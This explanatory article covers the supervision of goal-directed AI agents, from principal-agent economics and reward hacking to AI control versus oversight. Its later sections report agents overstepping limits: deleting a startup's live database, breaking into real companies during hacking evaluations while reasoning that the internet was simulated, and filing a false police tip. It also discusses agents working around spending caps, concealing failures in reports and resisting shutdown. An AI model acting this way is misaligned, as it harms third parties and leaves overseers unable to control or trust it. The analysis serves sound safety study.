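# Control, coordination and oversight of goal-directed AI agents

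## What changes when an AI system is given a goal instead of a prompt?

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and takes actions through software with limited human direction. Most of the agents that companies use in 2026 are built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A basic chatbot is a prompt-response assistant. A person types a request, the system returns one piece of text, and the person decides what to do with it. An agent can itself send an email, change a file or place an order. So far, people use agents mostly to write software, and less often for customer service, sales and finance.

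Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* that the AI field has for decades viewed all its systems as agents, some of them very simple. In the mid-2020s, developers expanded what language models could do by connecting them to search engines, code and email. In October 2024, the AI company Anthropic released a test feature that let its model, Claude, move a cursor and click buttons on a user's screen.

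### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, an engineer wraps it in a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes the next step, usually as a tool call, which is a single action taken through software, such as running a command or sending an email. The program carries out the call and adds the result, such as the contents of a file, an error message or someone's reply, to the record. It then passes the longer record back to the model, which writes the next step. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the goal is met or contains a question for a person, or when the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

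The usual stopping rule therefore depends on the model's own judgement, which can be wrong. In *Long-running Agents*, the engineer Osmani (2026) lists announcing "task complete" too early among the common faults of agents built for a single session, along with bugs that return several turns after the agent fixed them.

Larger tasks often involve several loops running at once. An agent called an orchestrator divides the task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, which each carry out one part and report back. The orchestrator can create subagents as the work goes along, so nobody has to plan the division beforehand.

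In most agents, a person's message still starts the loop. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes a design in which an event can start it instead, such as a scheduled time, a signal from another program or the end of a background job. The agent works through its loop, saves notes on what happened and stops until the next event. "Always-on" describes how the product feels to its user, since the agent is idle most of the time. When the agent does run, a person may not be present.

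### One late delivery, two instructions

Suppose that a factory's purchasing manager is waiting for an overdue shipment of parts and asks a prompt-response assistant to "draft an email to the late supplier". The assistant returns a few paragraphs. The manager reads them, removes a sentence that sounds too harsh, checks the order number and decides whether to send the email, so a bad draft wastes only a minute.

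Suppose instead that the manager has an agent with access to the company's email and order database, and tells it to "get the late delivery resolved by Friday". The agent searches the order records and finds the contract. It reads old emails to learn who handles the account, and writes to that person. It gets an automatic reply showing that the person is away until Monday, so it finds the address of the supplier's sales director and writes to them. The director answers that half the order could leave at once if the buyer pays for express freight. The agent looks up what an idle production line costs, accepts the offer, enters a new delivery date in the database and reports that the matter is resolved.

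A competent employee might have done the same. Still, the manager's one sentence handed over a string of decisions that the first instruction had left with the manager:

- whom to contact, and whether to go over the account handler's head;
- what to offer, here the price of express freight;
- which records to open, including correspondence that may have nothing to do with this order;
- when to stop, which meant deciding that half a shipment counts as "resolved".

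Data from real use show a similar but partial transfer of decisions to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and attributed each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. When the agent also made over 80% of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16. The study excluded non-interactive use, a substantial share of the activity, so people probably made a smaller share of decisions across all use.

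### What it means to pursue a goal

An agent is goal-directed if its actions over many steps tend towards one outcome and it tries another approach when one fails, as the agent in the example did when the automatic reply arrived. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the system wants anything. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, likewise separates agency from consciousness and self-motivation, and assumes that people supply the goals.

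A case from June 2026 illustrates the behavioural reading. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes giving Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar, with one line asking it to look through the software's dependencies for the cause, and then leaving the computer. The agent wrote test pages to reproduce the fault, opened them in a browser and devised its own way of taking screenshots. It edited the application's templates so that the page would simulate a keystroke, and it built a small local web server to collect measurements. Willison had asked for none of these steps. Partway through, a safeguard switched the session to a different model, Claude Opus, which read the transcript, continued with the same methods and found the fix. The pursuit of the goal continued after the model changed, which is much easier to explain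 if the goal is in the record that the loop passes along than if it is a desire held by one system.

### Degrees of agency

When Shavit and colleagues wrote their paper, GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model and could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They saw no clear line between such a model and an "agent", and proposed treating agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions.

*Goal complexity* is how hard the system's goals would be for a person to achieve, and how wide a range of goals it can handle. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that can only sort texts into "law" and "programming". *Environmental complexity* is how complex a setting the system can succeed in, including how many fields, parties and tools are involved and over how long a time. *Adaptability* is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service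 staff do this better than a rule-based phone menu. *Independent execution* is how reliably the system can reach its goals with little human intervention. The white paper's example is a car that drives itself under certain conditions, which has more independence than one that needs a driver throughout.

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. A chess program needs no help during a game, but it can act only on a board of 64 squares. The delivery agent scores fairly high on all four dimensions. Connecting the email assistant to the mail server and letting it send emails would be enough to raise its score on the second and fourth.

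The scheme still works well as a description, but it is less useful as a rule because its dimensions have no units, so a regulator could not use them to tell when a system becomes an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* offers something closer to a scale, with five levels defined by the role left to the user. This is practical because an organisation can choose that role, whatever the model is capable of.

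The 2023 paper, which mainly listed governance practices, also named the human parties. The developer builds the model. The deployer builds and runs the larger system around it, including the tools it can use. The user starts the agent and gives it a particular goal. A company may fill two of these roles or share one with another company. The principal, a term from the law and economics of delegation, is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. In the delivery example, the manager is the user and the factory's owner is the principal, a distinction that matters once the agent has spent the owner's money on freight.

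### How long and how widely agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The growth was in the longest stretches of work, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

By late 2026, the longest projects took agents days. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reports that an Anthropic engineer asked the new model to build an operating system, and that it created 1,000 agents, which finished the job in about eight days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which had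 taken an earlier model 11 days. These times cover whole projects, and a person may have stepped in along the way.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" that people often confuse with such durations. It measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take the expert two hours, and typically finishes them several times faster. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

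The best figures on how many organisations use agents come from surveys. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey reached 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions that it records what respondents report about their employers and does not count firms.

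Organisations can also deploy more agents without letting them act unsupervised. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year, down from 75% in July. Practices rarely change that much in a month, so some of the drop may be due to differences in who answered.

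### Control and oversight

Laws and standards commonly respond to the spread of such systems by calling for "human oversight". The phrase covers two activities, control and oversight, which work at different times and can fail separately. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how management research and AI policy use the two terms and proposes a distinction between them. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures, through limits set in advance or intervention while the system runs. Oversight sets policy for the system, reviews what it did, corrects the failures it finds and holds someone accountable.

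In the delivery example, capping what the agent may spend is control, and so is having a manager watch the run and halt it. Deciding whether agents may negotiate with suppliers at all is oversight, and so is reading the log on Monday. Whoever reads the log can discover that the agent paid too much for freight and change the rules for next time, but the agent has already spent the money.

A law meant to prevent harm can fall short if it requires "oversight", because a company can comply in good faith by reviewing logs. A company can also have a person approve what the software has already decided, which Manheim and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight". They fault the EU's AI Act for presenting oversight as effective without evidence and for leaving standards bodies to work out what the word requires. They want deployers to name the risk, the oversight method and the ways it can fail,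 and to argue that the method is sufficient. They add that for some systems, no existing method is sufficient.

The boundary between control and oversight can blur. An inspector at the end of a production line is part of the control system if that system is defined to include both the inspector and the machines, but an overseer if it includes only the machines. Manheim and Homewood concede this and let management choose the definition, provided it records the choice. For agents, it is usually enough to ask whether the check happens before the action takes effect. A filter can prevent a bad promise to a supplier if it checks the email before it is sent, but afterwards it can only report the promise.

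Agents make it harder to meet the preconditions for oversight and control. Oversight depends on noticing failures, which requires someone who understands what the system did. Control depends either on limits that someone can state beforehand or on a person who can judge the action in the moment. It is easy to state a spending cap but hard to define what would damage the relationship with the supplier. The manager turned to an agent because nobody could list in advance what getting the parts by Friday would take.

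## Why is a delegated goal harder to supervise than a single answer?

When a purchasing manager reads an assistant's draft email, all of the assistant's work is on the screen, and nothing happens until the manager acts. An agent told to "get the late delivery resolved by Friday" leaves the manager with a result and a series of actions that have already taken effect. Economists have studied a similar problem, called the principal-agent problem, since the 1970s. In it, one party, such as an employee, contractor or company manager, acts for another, and the two differ in their interests or in what they know.

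*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 account of the costs of delegation to AI agents. The principal, who delegates the work, spends money on monitoring the agent, and the agent spends money on showing that it can be trusted. Some loss remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. Giving an agent wider permissions saves the manager time on review but increases what can go wrong.

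### An instruction is an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goal a designer gives an AI agent to a contract. A complete contract would fix the reward for every action in every situation. People usually cannot write one, because they cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court could not verify some of the conditions. Their example is an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Law and custom supply the missing terms in contracts between people.

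An AI agent has no such backing unless someone builds it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an agent that OpenAI trained, using points as the reward, to play a boat-racing video game. The agent learned to spin in circles around targets that earned points, and it never finished the race.

The manager's instruction has similar gaps. It does not forbid the agent to threaten to sue, reveal what an idle production line costs or promise next year's business in return for quick shipping. A colleague would know not to do these things without being told. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives a bigger example, an agent told to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months with $100,000. The user has not said which platform to use, which customers to approach or how the agent may market to them. Kolt also cites Stuart Russell's warning that a system pursuing an objective will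 often set whatever the objective omits to an extreme value. For example, an agent whose only objective was delivery by Friday would pay any price for freight.

The problem has eased somewhat since 2018. The boat-racing agent had only points to guide it, whereas a language model has learned from human writing, much of it about how people treat suppliers, customers and colleagues. As a result, it can often fill gaps in its instructions sensibly. This general knowledge helps less with local facts, such as a private understanding that the factory never accepts split shipments from this supplier.

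The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) summarises work by Oliver Hart and others on a partial remedy for incomplete contracts, which is to specify who has the right to decide in cases the contract does not cover. With most agents, the agent decides by default, because its loop continues unless the model's output contains a question. If the manager adds "ask me before spending more than $500", the instruction is still incomplete, but one decision returns to the manager. This helps only up to a point, because an agent that asks about everything saves the manager no work.

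### What the supervisor cannot see

In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) distinguishes two reasons why a principal struggles to judge an agent. With *hidden action*, the principal cannot observe what the agent does and sees only an outcome that depends partly on luck. A patient who recovers slowly cannot tell whether the doctor was careless or the illness was hard to treat. If luck played no part, the patient could infer the doctor's effort from the outcome. With *hidden information*, the principal may see the action but lacks the knowledge on which the agent based it, and so cannot tell whether it was right.

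Hidden action is the easier of the two to reduce for an AI agent, because the program that runs the loop can log every tool call. That is a fuller record than most employers have of their staff. A manager can see from the log that the agent accepted express freight at 2:14 on Thursday, but can't tell whether a better offer was available without also reading the emails, contract and order records that the agent read.

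Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, trace this gap to how language models work. Each agent acts on its own context, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, and its supervisor has usually not read the same text. The model's behaviour also depends on billions of numerical parameters, which researchers can read out but can rarely translate into reasons. The supervisor may see little or none of the intermediate reasoning, and an explanation the agent gives afterwards may be a reconstruction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures, and that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors.

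Rauba and colleagues hold that unequal information is harmless when the agent reports truthfully and shares the principal's goal, but the agent must also be competent. An agent that misreads "units" as "pallets" will place an order forty times too large and report it truthfully, and the manager will have no reason to doubt the report.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Rewarding an agent for good measured results can lead it to neglect work that is harder to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A higher reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. Teachers paid by their students' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more goods of lower quality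 or take poor care of the machines.

The model implies that a flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the work well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time.

An AI agent earns no wage, but training has a similar effect. Developers run a model on many tasks, score the results and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this process. Suppose the principal gives some quality of the work a weight *w*, and the scoring system gives it a weight *r*. The trained agent then behaves as if the quality had the weight

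λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the score covers it, and (1 − λ)*w* if the score misses it.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than the principal's real aim, drives the agent's behaviour. For example, fast delivery and the supplier's goodwill might matter equally to the factory, each with a *w* of 1, while the score covers only delivery, with an *r* of 1. If λ is 0.5, delivery keeps its weight of 1 and goodwill's weight falls to 0.5. If each quality rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into delivery, although the factory wants an even split.

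Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable. It follows from their axioms, but these assume that the score misses something and that λ is above zero. The proof does not establish how large λ is for a real agent, and a small λ would make the distortion small.

### Too many paths to test

A company can test a system that sorts invoices by giving it thousands of invoices and counting the mistakes. An agent that chooses one of ten tools at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of tool use, and the text of each email it writes can vary too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all the action sequences or failures beforehand. Testing many steps also costs far more than testing single answers, and the researchers consider broad coverage too expensive for most deployers.

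Tests need to cover the important kinds of failure, not every path, but Wang and Huang are pessimistic about that too. They assume that an agent with *T* tools has at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 qualities to check, one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact, where α is the share of pairs that do. If every pair interacts and the developer can run five checks per tool, an agent with ten tools gets 50 checks for 55 qualities, or 91% coverage. An agent with forty tools gets 200 checks for 820 qualities, or 24%.

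The calculation gives quadratic growth because it assumes that each interacting pair adds something no other check can reveal. But one check often reveals a lot. If the parts arrive on Friday at the agreed price, many combinations of email, search and database must have worked. Checks of final results are worse at catching side effects, such as a supplier who will not deal with the factory again. The calculation is therefore a reason to expect testing to fall behind as agents gain tools, but it can't be used to predict by how much.

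### Small error rates over many steps

An agent is also less likely to complete a long task without error than to get any single step right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 300 steps, it is about 5%.

Error recovery greatly improves these odds. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs half of its errors before they do harm has about a 61% chance of finishing 100 steps without a lasting error. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance is about 90%. To recover, the agent needs a signal that something went wrong and a way to undo it. A coding agent whose change breaks a test sees the failure and can try again. An agent that emails confidential prices to the wrong supplier gets no error message and cannot take the email back. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software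 Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in its transcripts, where models had become much better at adapting to mistakes but still struggled in settings without clear feedback.

Real steps are not independent either. If the agent misreads the order number at step three, the mistake stays in its record and affects everything after it. Errors therefore cluster in fewer runs. For the same average error rate, more than 37% of runs have no errors, and the bad runs have many.

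Researchers have tried to estimate how the risk of failure grows with task length by comparing success on short and long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might face a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length. An agent that succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Ord interpreted this model's fit to the data as a sign that the agents of the time recovered poorly from earlier mistakes.

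Ord withdrew the hypothesis in 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later analyses which found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. They fitted a curve in which the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the time scale. The risk of failure is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is lower. Estimates of κ for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9.

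For a given 50% horizon, a falling risk means that more of the failures come early. The 14 minutes shrink to about nine if κ is 0.9, and to under a minute if κ is 0.6. METR's 2025 data suggest a falling risk. Tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time, whereas a constant risk would make them about three times shorter.

These figures for 99% come from extending a curve well beyond the data, so they show only how much the answer depends on the curve's shape. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* raises a deeper problem. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and the surviving runs are mostly easy ones. The failure rate then appears to fall even if no agent becomes safer as it works. An agent that has run well for an hour may therefore need just as much watching in the second.

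### Fifty hours of review in every hour

If tests cannot settle the matter beforehand, a person could in principle check each action as it comes. Suppose a company runs twenty agents and each makes 300 tool calls an hour, for a total of 6,000. At 30 seconds a call, each hour of operation would require 50 hours of review, so the company would need fifty reviewers working without a break.

Thirty seconds may also be too little time to review a request. A request to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of the accounts, so the reviewer has to check. The calculation also assumes that people stay attentive through thousands of routine requests, which they generally do not.

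One reviewer can handle 120 calls an hour, or 2% of the total. With a random sample of that size, the company would miss a single disastrous call 98 times out of 100. It can do better by having software pick out the risky calls, but then no person checks the other 98%, and the company relies on the software not to let a disastrous call through. Kolt calls proposals to use other AI agents as monitors promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and people may relax once monitors are in place.

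The burden of supervision matters most when nobody can reverse an agent's action, such as paying a fraudster or publishing a trade secret. By contrast, someone can correct a wrong delivery date the next day. In a 1960 passage that Kolt quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". He argued that people who use such a machine should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

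### Safeguards as obstacles

People value an agent largely because it gets past obstacles. In the delivery example, the agent received an automatic reply from an absent account handler and found someone else to write to. An agent that stopped at the first error message would be little more useful than a prompt-response assistant.

Many safeguards appear to the agent in the same form as ordinary obstacles. Suppose the order system rejects the express freight because it costs more than a $500 limit. The rejection enters the agent's record as a line of text, much as a mistyped address or a broken connection would. If the agent then splits the freight into two $300 orders, it is working around an obstacle to its goal, as it did with the automatic reply. The manager would welcome the earlier workaround but be alarmed by this one, because the two obstacles exist for different reasons, which the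 instruction did not cover.

Training can strengthen the tendency. If developers score an agent on whether it completes the task, but not on how it gets past barriers, then getting past barriers of every kind raises its score. This is another case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, in which respecting limits is the unmeasured task. The same reasoning applies to interruption, because an agent switched off on Wednesday will not get the parts by Friday. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it is willing to be corrected, redirected or shut down by the people in charge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count corrigibility among the problems of matching an agent's objective to what people want.

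Still, an agent will not necessarily work around a limit. A language model can often tell from the wording that a spending limit is deliberate, and developers can train it to stop and ask. They can also write rejection messages that make the purpose clear. "Orders above $500 need the manager's approval" is less likely to prompt a workaround than "Error: amount invalid". A limit that the agent technically cannot bypass is safer than either, because it does not depend on how the agent interprets the message.

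### What an agent does not have to lose

Principal-agent theory describes these difficulties well, but its best-known remedies work on people. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the main remedy with a gold mine. A miner who works hard has a two-thirds chance of a $2,000 find and otherwise brings up $500 worth. A miner who slacks has a one-third chance of the large find. The employer cannot see the miner's effort, so on a flat wage the miner has no reason to work hard, and the employer can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for a large find is enough to get the miner to work hard, and it raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

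The bonus motivates the miner because he or she wants money. Kolt argues that pay, monitoring and penalties, the usual ways of governing human agents, work poorly on AI agents. An AI agent does not by default value money or freedom, so a bonus, a fine or a prison sentence would not motivate it. It also has no career to protect and does not bear the cost of legal liability. Developers could try to give it such interests, but an agent that valued its own resources would have a conflict of interest with its user, which agency law exists to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

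Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong fault, because human agents tend to cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost, and offering it a bonus would have done little to prevent this. The contrast between human and AI agents is now less sharp, because some experiments have found models pursuing goals that nobody gave them.

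Incentives still matter for the companies involved. Many AI services charge by the amount of computation, and the customer cannot easily tell how much the job needed. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats this as moral hazard, the economists' term for the temptation that arises when one party cannot see what the other does. It models a contract in which payment depends on the quality of the output, while the seller chooses which model to run and how much computation to use. The seller is in the same position as the miner in the gold mine example, and the old remedy can work in this case.

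Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that restrictions can replace rewards. A firm that cannot measure an employee's main work well should limit the other things that employee may do on company time. They use this to explain why bureaucrats face more rules than salespeople on commission. An AI agent whose work is hard to measure, and which nobody can pay, is an extreme case of this problem, so their theory supports tight limits on what it can do.

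Arrow noticed that economic models fitted even human agents imperfectly. For example, a doctor's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers, so patients rely on the professional ethics doctors learn during their education, and on reputation and formal punishment. Developers attempt something like this education when they train a model to be honest and respect limits, but reputation and punishment have no obvious counterpart for an AI agent.

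### Ordinary delegation and ordinary IT risk

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that none of it is new. Companies have always delegated work under incomplete contracts to people whose reasons they could not inspect. They also run software that acts too fast for people to review each action. No bank has an employee approve each card payment, so the 50 hours calculated above are only a reason not to supervise agents that way.

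Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop a broad version of this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect people to remain in control of AI through methods other fields already use, such as auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and narrow access rights. They also doubt that anyone would trust important decisions to a system that took instructions too literally. The system would have to prove itself in less critical work long before then, and its lack of common sense would show.

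The arguments that speed, copying and opaque reasoning have changed the problem can each be answered separately. Payment systems are faster than any agent. Copying can help the supervisor as well as harm, because a developer who corrects a fault in one model corrects it in every copy, while an employer has to retrain staff one by one. An employee's reasoning is opaque too, and a supervisor can routinely put an agent through the same situation a thousand times to see how often it goes wrong, which an employer cannot do with an employee.

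A payment system is safe at high speed because it follows fixed rules that engineers can specify and test. Employees can work without fixed rules because they act slowly enough for others to notice, make different mistakes from one another, and have something to lose. An agent given a goal exercises an employee's discretion at close to a machine's speed, and it may do so in a thousand copies that share the same blind spot. Existing controls for software assume that someone knows what correct behaviour looks like, and existing controls for staff assume slowness, variety and personal stakes, so an agent can fall outside both sets of assumptions.

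Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise gradual promotion as a safeguard, and it does filter out plainly unfit agents. It is less effective against failures that appear only when an agent has more tools, longer tasks or access to something it can irreversibly damage, because the agent's earlier work did not include those conditions. It also depends on companies waiting for evidence before promoting an agent, which competition may discourage.

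The objection is largely right about the tools. Access limits, logs, cut-offs and staged deployment are old ideas, and a company that applied them strictly would remove much of the danger described here. But the objection is less persuasive as a reason to leave existing arrangements alone, because a company that gives an agent an employee's login has usually set the permissions on the assumption that the user would be a person who works at human speed and has a job to lose.

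## What have agents done that nobody asked them to do?

In the delivery example, an agent that ran into a $500 limit split the freight into two smaller orders. That case was hypothetical, but in 2026 real agents deleted a company's data, broke into computers and sent the police a false tip, all while working on goals that didn't call for any of these actions.

Four explanations compete for most of these cases, and each calls for a different repair:

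- *Misunderstanding.* The agent has a false picture of its instructions or surroundings. If someone corrects the picture, it should stop.
- *Poor judgement.* The agent has the facts it needs but weighs them badly, for instance by deleting something when it could have asked.
- *Narrow pursuit of task success.* Training has rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by whatever means worked, so it presses on even when the facts tell against it.
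- *A motive of its own.* The agent acts for an end that nobody gave it, against its instructions. As with goals in general, this describes behaviour and not feelings.

A single incident rarely shows which explanation is right. Researchers can learn more by rerunning the same situation with one detail changed, as they have for some of the cases below.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS is a startup that makes software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where engineers test changes before they go live, when it found a mismatch in its login details. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent then deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, without asking for help. This erased the live database and the volume's backups. The AI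 Incident Database quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as writing that the deletion took 9 seconds.

Two safeguards were missing. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page records that the agent used an access token with broad permissions, when work on a staging environment should not have needed the power to delete live data. Railway also delayed deletions elsewhere in its service, but Tom's Hardware quotes the company's admission that requests like the agent's ran immediately "with no way to undo it". Railway has since changed this.

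The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage that harmed PocketOS and its customers. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, the company had to use a three-month-old backup, and rental firms started the weekend without recent reservations and sign-ups. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups.

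The OECD entry attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, while Crane's account suggests poor judgement. Crane asked the agent why it deleted the volume, but an explanation given afterwards can't establish which account is right. The fix depends little on the answer. A careless employee or a faulty script with the same token could have deleted the same volume just as quickly, so PocketOS is a good example for sceptics who regard agents as an ordinary IT risk.

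### Break-ins during security tests

The next case is harder to explain as ordinary IT risk. Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, where the model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. The prompts said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

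The three incidents went differently:

| Model | What it did | Known harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public registry | 15 real systems ran the package; the model used one security company's credentials to enter its database | Wrote that the internet was simulated and continued |
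| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Several safeguards were missing. Neither company had checked that the test environment was sealed, and nobody watched the runs live. The prompts did not say which systems were out of bounds. Anthropic had also left off the filters that block hacking in its public products so it could measure what the model could do, but leaving them off is safe only if the test environment is sealed.

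The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed any of them for months. Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 past runs and found all three by the second day. The two victims it could reach at first had not detected the intrusions.

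In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion that the search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### From a false belief to recklessness

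In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had been misinformed, and in their written reasoning they treated the real systems as part of the exercise for most of each run. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) in August went further, saying the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

In September, Anthropic published tests of whether better information would stop the models, as it should if misunderstanding were the whole explanation. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from chosen points, edited the evidence the model saw and checked whether its actions changed. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

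The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs from the run, without the history of the attack. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system, so the model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it had no attack to finish. Early in the original run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", before finding reasons to conclude that the internet was staged.

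Anthropic now identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The company also conceded that in July it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. An automated monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested one that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

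Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 had assumed that the real company was a permitted target. It went ahead much less often in reruns where researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Misunderstanding therefore explains a good part of its behaviour, along with poor judgement in never checking that assumption. The internal research model carried on attacking in most reruns, so it may have been luck that it stopped by itself in July, which had seemed reassuring at the time.

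Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right in this case, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real system.

### Forms submitted on real websites

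Unlike most work, security tests involve asking a model to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder conduct, some of it outside such tests. Claude exploited a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, got around restrictions on protected or paid data, evaded limits on its web-fetching tool, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

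In the best-known case, which began on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the agent filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never forwarded to the police, so it caused investigators little trouble. The department still objected that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

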